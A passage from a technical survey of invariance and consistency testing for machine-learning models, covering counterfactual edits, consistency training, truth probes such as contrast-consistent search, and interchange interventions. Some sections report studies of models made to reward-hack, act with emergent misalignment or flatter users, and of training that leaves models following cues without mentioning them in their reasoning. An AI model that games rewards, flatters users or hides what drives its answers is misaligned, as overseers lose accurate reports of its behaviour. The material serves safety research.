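Training on word replacements improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the other five. Training on insertions helped with insertions and deletions but cut accuracy on negation from 69% to 55%. A developer who trained and tested on insertions alone would have seen only the improvement. Training on phrase replacements reduced accuracy on other types less, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

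Training on narrow edits sometimes helps. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

The variety of edits mattered more than the number of edited examples. With SNLI data fixed at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, whose sentences come from other sources. Adding more edited data with the usual mix of edit types helped only up to about 2,000 examples. After that, unedited data did better.

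The editors also strengthened an existing cue by making contradictions even more common among pairs whose hypothesis contained a word such as "not". On a test where such words don't signal a contradiction, a model trained on edited data got 49.6% right, compared with 57.5% for one trained on unedited data.

### Editors who guess the context

An editor can also misjudge why the original text reads as it does. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies an editor, human or machine, who guesses the most likely circumstances behind a text and edits it on that assumption.

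In their example, a model predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, and the rest are sarcastic.

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | positive tone | negative tone |
| Sarcastic | neutral tone | positive tone |

If half the reviewers like the product, a review with a positive tone has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward fan. The editor assumes it does and writes a version with a negative tone. But a sarcastic critic could have written the same review, and if that critic had liked the product, the tone would have been neutral. Counterfactual invariance requires the model to treat all three tones alike, while this edit covers only positive and negative.

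The omission matters most if the training data contain no neutral reviews. Given a neutral review, the editor could infer that it came from a sarcastic fan and write a positive version, which would link all three tones. Mouli and colleagues prove that a guessing editor's edits don't generally guarantee counterfactual invariance, even when the editor works on every possible input. In their counterexample, only a constant function is fully invariant, but the edits also permit a function with two different outputs.

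They suggest showing editors several plausible contexts for each text instead of letting them settle on one. They report no experiment, so it is unknown how often the problem affects real editors. A tester should still expect the same editor to leave the same gap in both the training data and the test, so the model would pass.

### Matching rewards across paired prompts

Developers now try to train invariance into chatbots, whose answers have no single label to keep or flip. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is described as Black or white, or as female or male. They sorted the pairs into three classes:

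- *Invariant* pairs should get equivalent answers, as with a request for cooking instructions.
- *Dependent* pairs need different answers, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
- *Agnostic* pairs allow either approach, as with advice before a blind date.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made a small language model more helpful but also increased the differences between its answers to invariant pairs. The reward model was partly responsible. It scored a response higher when it was paired with the version of the prompt it had been written for, so the language model could increase its reward by tailoring its answers. The reward model also gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man, but that preference alone would not have increased the differences, because the training algorithm compares only responses to the same prompt.

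To counter this, Demir and colleagues compare the two sets of responses under one prompt. Let x be the prompt about a woman and x′ the prompt about a man, with responses y and y′. Let r be the reward, and let τ swap gendered words such as "she" and "he". For the woman's prompt, the training penalty is

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])²,

where E is the average over the model's responses. There is a matching penalty for x′. The penalty is zero if responses written for the man, once reworded for the woman, score as well on average as the responses written for her. It tolerates harmless differences in wording, but it also can't detect two different answers that happen to earn the same average reward.

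Demir and colleagues also tried training a model to give similar next-word probabilities under both prompts. This model did well on tests with fixed answer choices, but its longer answers diverged between the two prompts. When asked about the role of a male change management executive, it described general leadership tasks, but when asked about a female one, it made gender inclusion a central part of the job.

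In open-ended tests, language-model judges gave the reward-matching method the highest scores for invariance and ordinary reinforcement learning the lowest. General helpfulness was similar. Individual judgments were noisy, since the judges saw one response at a time and agreed only modestly beyond chance. Reward matching slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. By the end of training, the model's yes-or-no decisions in DiscrimEval differed more between groups than they had before reinforcement learning.

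The effect on appropriate uses of race and gender was mixed. When Demir and colleagues also trained on dependent pairs and on prompts that involve no person, but applied the penalty only to invariant pairs, the judges' scores for dependent pairs stayed near their starting level. Under ordinary training, those scores fell. But on multiple-choice questions where the groups should be treated differently, the reward-matching model was less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, which may be a sign of over-invariance.

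Every test used prompts the model had not seen in training, but all compared the same groups, Black with white or female with male. The results therefore don't show whether the model would also treat older and younger users alike.

### When consistency training strengthens a fault

Demir and colleagues use an outside reward model to judge answers. *Consistency training* usually needs no outside judge, because it trains a model to behave consistently across related inputs or repeated samples. In one version, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the developer records the model's answer to a neutral question and trains the model to give the same answer when the user hints at a different one. This works well if the original answer was good.

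Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when it wasn't. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models in which they had deliberately created one of four faults:

- *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored;
- *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behavior that develops after training on narrow examples such as risky financial advice;
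- *sycophancy*, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem;
- reliance on a spurious cue, such as a mention of "ambiance" in a restaurant review.

The table shows how often each fault decreased across methods, then the average change in its rate under BCT and under a related method that matches the model's internal activations.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | BCT | Activation matching |
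|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious cue | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Consistency training did not systematically change how much models relied on the spurious cue, possibly because every version of a review can mention ambiance. A model can then be perfectly consistent across versions and still rely on that mention.

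Africa and Mani propose that consistency training tends to suppress brittle faults, which come and go as the prompt or sampling changes, and to amplify stable ones. As indirect evidence, they compared a smaller and a larger model's answers to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where they usually followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

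They also prove that when a method samples several answers and trains on the one with the highest score, selection amplifies the fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and suppresses it if they are less likely to. Where selection amplifies the fault, sampling more answers makes it worse. For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method samples three. If sycophantic answers always score highest, the method selects one 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If they always score lowest, it selects one only 22% of the time (0.6³).

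This mechanism explains only some of the results. In most of the experiments, an answer's score was a poor predictor of whether it was faulty, and training on a single unselected answer often worked about as well. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the reduction in brittle faults to retraining on the model's own generated answers, whose style and content differ from its usual output. The exception was sycophancy, which did not rise when they trained models on one unselected answer per prompt but rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their own drafts.

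Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier studies found that BCT and activation matching reduced sycophancy, but their models were usually not sycophantic on the neutral prompts. Africa and Mani's models often were, so training copied that sycophancy to the other prompts.

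An invariance test could miss this kind of damage. If a model confirms a user's wrong answer regardless of how the user phrases it, the model will pass any test that only rephrases the question, and it will score higher the more consistently it confirms wrong answers.

### Reserving whole families of edits

Developers normally hold back some examples for testing. When they train a model on edits, they also need to hold back entire families of edits, such as all paraphrases or all name changes.

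In visual control tasks, an agent's score can depend heavily on which image changes it was trained on. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) trained agents to spin an object while the image changed in irrelevant ways. An agent trained on altered colors scored 973 when the test changed colors, but only 227 when the test used difficult video backgrounds. One trained on images overlaid with other pictures scored 882 and 464 on the same two tests. Training on both kinds of change raised the scores to 984 and 833, but that training covered both kinds of test, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle a third kind of change.

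Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained language models on CheckList-style tests and held some back at three levels:

1. a single behavior, such as handling a negated positive statement;
2. a whole class of behaviors, such as everything to do with negation;
3. a whole type of test, such as all invariance tests.

Training greatly improved performance on new examples of the behaviors it covered, but sometimes lowered performance on other behaviors and on ordinary data. Some models learned degenerate solutions that passed the tests but failed badly on ordinary data. Invariance training alone allows this, because a model that gives the same output for every input passes every invariance test. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data prevented these failures and improved scores on the behaviors held out of training.

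Testing on reserved families can also show that a method works for one model and not another. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models with BCT to resist one kind of misleading cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They reserved five other kinds, including a user's stated preference and worked examples with wrong answers. Both models followed the trained cue less often. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on the reserved cues, but GPT OSS 20B did not improve significantly on average, mainly because it became more likely to stick to a wrong answer that the testers had inserted earlier in the conversation.

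As another side effect, BCT made the models less likely to mention a cue when they followed it, including on reserved cues. This makes the remaining influence harder to spot in a model's written reasoning. Imran and colleagues reduced the problem by training on how often the model chooses the suggested answer. If it does so 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, training pushes the 40% toward 5% and places no direct constraint on the reasoning. Both models then followed reserved cues less often, and neither mentioned them significantly less often.

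The changes reserved for testing have to differ enough from those used in training for the test to be informative. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models on some prompt formats and tested them on others, and agreement on the reserved formats generally rose with the number of training formats. That is useful evidence about new formats, but a model could learn to ignore formatting and still react to a user's gender. Testing on word replacements is also less informative if the training data already include phrase replacements.

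A developer should reserve at least one label-flipping family of edits as well as a label-preserving one, since a model could otherwise pass by ignoring most edits. The developer should choose these families before training, because a family is no longer reserved once its results are used to adjust the model. Some developers may reserve each family in turn and train a separate model each time. This evaluates the training method well, but if the final model is trained on every family, no reserved family is left to test it.

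A pass on a reserved family can restore much of the evidence that training removed. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have learned to rely on the customer's opinion or to have learned only to ignore the trained edits. Both kinds of model would pass new city swaps, so the odds stay even. If the first kind would also pass a reserved family of paraphrases, but the second has only a 20% chance, a pass makes the first five times as likely as the second. Passing another reserved family with the same chance would make it 25 times as likely, provided that passing one family does not make the second kind more likely to pass the other.

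That condition may fail if the same person or program makes all the edits. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77% of the time, so edited text can have a recognizable style. A model that has learned to respond to that style might also pass the test on a reserved family of edits. Developers can reduce this risk by having a different editor write the reserved edits and by including some naturally occurring pairs.

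## Testing consistency inside the network

A model trained on edited pairs may pass similar tests without tracking the target variable, but a tester with access to the network can also look for that variable inside it. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The tester might find that these numbers encode the customer's opinion, or only the presence of words like "great".

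Examining a model's activations is especially useful when its answers may not reflect the information it has. A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. A probe can sometimes detect the difference, but training one usually requires labeled examples, and the right labels for hard questions may be unknown.

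### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed training a probe without labels by using a fact about truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question q, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write one version that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and another that ends in "No" (x⁻).
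2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe that converts the activations into a probability p that the text is true.

The training minimizes this loss, averaged over the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

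The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition without distinguishing anything, much as a constant model passes every invariance test. The second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero, so it penalizes such a probe. Always giving 0.5 results in a loss of 0.25, while giving 0.9 and 0.1 results in a loss of 0.01.

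The probe's answer to q is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The loss does not determine which answers mean "true", because a consistent probe that reversed all its answers would have the same loss. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation was more accurate.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), which suggests that the activations still contained the right answers.

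### Why any yes-or-no feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy these consistency conditions perfectly. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy them.

Let h(q) be any function that gives each question a 0 or a 1. For example, it might be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

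p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Both terms of the loss are zero:

- The first is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.
- The second is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.

The probe's output is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q). The animal probe therefore outputs "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" and still has a perfect loss. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such probes, and only one is right on every question. As in the earlier result f(x) = h(M(x)), the consistency condition does not restrict h.

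The theorem shows that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Because the animal appears in both x⁺ and x⁻, such a probe needs activations that depend on the *combination* of the animal and the final "Yes" or "No".

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that probes do learn irrelevant features in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the inserted word perfectly.

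In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The opinions were random, but the probes predicted them instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the final label, rather than representing her opinion as such.

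In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies, but it never stated her opinion about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

The consistency conditions may also contribute little to CCS's accuracy. A simpler method made similar predictions by finding the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their final words, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

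Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks for future methods. One is to insert an unrelated feature and measure how well the probe predicts both that feature and the truth. Another is to reword the prompt, which amounts to an invariance test of the probe. When they prefaced factual questions with instructions to interpret each one literally and avoid common myths, probes on Chinchilla became more accurate. If a probe had found the model's knowledge, its accuracy should not have depended on these instructions.

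They expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency conditions. Predicting text often requires a model to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### Later truth probes

Training a model to give wrong answers under a known condition can help separate its knowledge from its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that make systematic errors only when the prompt contains the name "Bob". Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, so they did more than predict the model's output.

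Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They add both "Yes" and "No" to each statement, so the probe scores four texts. A *contradiction index* then measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

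CI = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no).

This would catch a probe that detects only whether a statement is about women, because the probe would give both statements the same answer. But the construction in Farquhar's proof still works for any feature that differs within the pair. Suppose a probe detects only the word "not", and the statements are "Women are good leaders" and "Women are not good leaders". It could give the first statement 1 with "Yes" and 0 with "No", and the reverse for the second. Its contradiction index would be 1 · 0 + 0 · 1 = 0, a perfect score.

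An accuracy test would show that this probe does barely better than chance. In the dataset of negated pairs, "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so the word alone classifies only about 53% of statements correctly. But measuring accuracy requires labels, which CCS was designed to avoid.

Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32. By comparison, the index differed by 0.07 between a dataset of negated pairs and one that also included rephrased pairs. They conclude that the scores reflect an understanding of negation. The control shows that "ttt" cannot replace "not", but a probe that relied on the word "not" rather than its meaning might also have failed. A sentence such as "There is not the slightest doubt that women are good leaders" would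 help separate the two explanations, because it contains "not" without reversing the claim.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a character also changes what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they trained probes on 800 statements labeled true and 800 labeled false, then applied them to models playing figures such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on matched topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that responded only to whether a claim is true by modern knowledge should score both kinds alike.

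The researchers set the probe's scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
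| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

*Open Character Training* is a more thorough method that also trains the model on a character's values and self-descriptions. The last row comes from a model trained on harmful material and tested on different claims. Its probe score covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators, while its other two columns cover a wider range of claims, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

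The model trained on 300 answers identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually backed down when someone challenged its false claims, and its probe scores barely rose. The probe agrees with how the model responded to challenges, and the two together are better evidence than either alone. For individual claims, though, the probe's score correlated only weakly with whether the model defended the claim (r = 0.21).

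Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might measure how plausible or likely a statement is, instead of whether the model treats it as true. Their results also depend on which layer they probe. A probe trained on plain text and applied to statements in Llama's chat format ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

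### Swapping activations between inputs

An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use that information to produce its answer. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues use an *interchange intervention* to test whether it does. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from the second run into the first, and check how the output changes.

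In one example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The tester suspects that the network first calculates x + y and stores the result at a location L. With the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The tester then runs that input again, but replaces the activations at L with the ones L has when the input is (4, 5, 6). If L holds x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use L, it should still output 6.

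The result 12 fits the hypothesis, but it also fits others. If L held y + z, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. A different second input separates these possibilities:

| What L holds | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

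Geiger and colleagues require the network to produce the predicted output for every pair of inputs, which would rule out these rival hypotheses. A real network has too many possible inputs to test every pair, so the tester has to choose pairs for which the likely rivals predict different outputs.

The second input also determines whether the swap is an invariance test or a directional test. The input (2, 1, 8) has the same x + y as (1, 2, 3), so copying L from it should leave the output at 6. A location the network never uses would pass this test too, so the tester needs other swaps that should change the output.

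For the airline tweets, the tester would still need to vary opinion and adjectives independently. Suppose the first tweet is "Great, another four hours in Denver" and the second is "The crew got us to Dallas an hour ahead of schedule". If the network bases its label on an opinion stored at L, copying L from the second tweet into the first should change the label from negative to positive. If L instead stores whether the tweet contains a positive adjective, and the network relies on that, the same copy should change the label from positive to negative.

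Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained on a difficult test of logical inference. One, based on BERT, was 88% accurate, and the other 46%. Using interventions, they found that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic that determined the right answers, but they found no sign of this in the weaker network.

### When the mapping does the work

A network may not store a variable in one place, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers interventions on variables that several parts of a network represent together. In practice, researchers train a reversible mapping, usually a linear one much like a rotation, that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then reverse the mapping.

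But the definition of a match between a network and an algorithm doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if testers may use any reversible mapping, they can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input;
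- for each possible output, some setting of each layer's activations produces it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and then select activations that produce that output. The tester would then credit the network with a calculation that the mapping performed.

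Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that could not solve the task, a case their theorem does not cover. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". They tested whether Pythia language models follow an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear. With a complex mapping, even randomly initialized models, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm's predictions on 100% of held-out swaps.

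That result makes a perfect match worthless as evidence when the mapping is this flexible, because a network with random weights also passes.

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. They call the constructed mapping a form of "extreme overfitting". In another experiment, their mappings failed to match an algorithm that simply copies the first part of the input, scoring only about 50%. They suspect the mappings were not complex enough.

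One response is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training. Their success rose with the model's accuracy on the task, which makes the close match informative. But a linear mapping can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store variables this way.

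Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a complex probe can compute a variable that the network itself never computes. They proposed measuring how accuracy increases with the probe's complexity, or checking how easily the probe memorizes arbitrary labels, but never settled on one method. A tester using interchange interventions can at least report results for several mappings and test each mapping on an untrained copy of the network.

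### Better controls for internal features

Some work tests internal features against specific rival explanations. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model reason step by step. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared features between prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked for a direct answer.

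Increasing one such feature at the first generated token raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, even though the prompt asked for a direct answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead gave 79.3%. The feature therefore affects how the model answers, but it might represent a wordy style rather than reasoning.

To test this, He and colleagues told the model to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but not to do any calculations. This activated the feature less than asking for a direct answer did. Prompts that encouraged reasoning without the phrase "step by step", such as "Solve carefully", activated it strongly.

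The control is good evidence against the formatting explanation. It is weaker evidence that the feature represents reasoning itself, because the model might be responding to the instruction to reason or not. Giving the model finished passages with and without real calculations, after identical instructions, would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

In another experiment, He and colleagues suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though its answers became slightly longer, so long answers were not enough to maintain accuracy. Suppressing 25 unrelated features by a similar amount would show how much of the drop came from disrupting the network in general.

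Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, build a safeguard against over-invariance into their definition of an invariant feature. Activations should be similar for "What is the official language of France?" and "Which language holds official status in France?", but different for "What is the national currency of France?". For each direction v in the space of activations, they compute

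λ(v) = (variation when the meaning changes) / (variation when only the wording changes).

They keep the directions with the highest λ. They add a small constant to the denominator, so a direction along which the activations never change has a λ of zero and doesn't count as invariant.

They then swapped the part of the activations along these directions between sentences and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. For Mistral-7B, the divergence was 0.04 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34 when it came from a related sentence with a different meaning, and 0.97 when it came from an unrelated group of sentences. The eight other models showed the same pattern.

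These swaps support the claim that the selected directions affect the output. But a direction that detects the word "language" could also score well, because both questions about France's language contain the word and the question about its currency does not. The tester could check whether a direction tracks the word or the meaning by adding a paraphrase without the word, such as "What do people officially speak in France?", and a question that uses the word but asks something else, such as "What language family does French belong to?".

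Dasgupta and colleagues also found that replacing the remaining part of the activations changed the output, whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a different meaning. That part therefore probably still carried some of the meaning, not just style.

### Tracing why rewording changes an answer

Swapping activations can also help explain why a model fails an invariance test. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in school mathematics problems or rewrote numbers, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a model solved the original problem and failed the reworded one.

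For each of 60 flips per model, the researchers used *activation patching*. They reran the reworded problem and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the changed tokens with those from the original problem. They repeated this for every layer and recorded whether the model gave the right answer again.

| Model | Flips after a name change | Flips after a number rewording | Right answer restored by patching |
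|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures pass through a few identifiable places in the network, while those of the other two models involve many places at once. They also tracked each layer's top prediction for the next word. In all three models, the predictions for the original and reworded problems diverged at earlier layers when the answer flipped. In Mistral, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it did not.

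Surprisingly, patching never worked for Qwen. If two problems have the same number of tokens, restoring the changed tokens at the first layer should nearly recreate the original problem, and with it the right answer. One possible reason for the failure is that rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens and shift the rest of the text, so that the patch no longer lines up. Comparing name changes that keep the number of tokens the same with those that don't would test this.

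The flip rates for number rewordings are also surprisingly high for such a small edit. Before looking for a cause inside the network, a tester should read some of the answers to check that the scoring program didn't reject "5 dollars" because the answer key had "5".

Locating the failures did not make them easy to repair. Han and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations for the original and reworded problems and used it to correct the models as they ran. This fixed only 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. Llama's higher repair rate fits their explanation.
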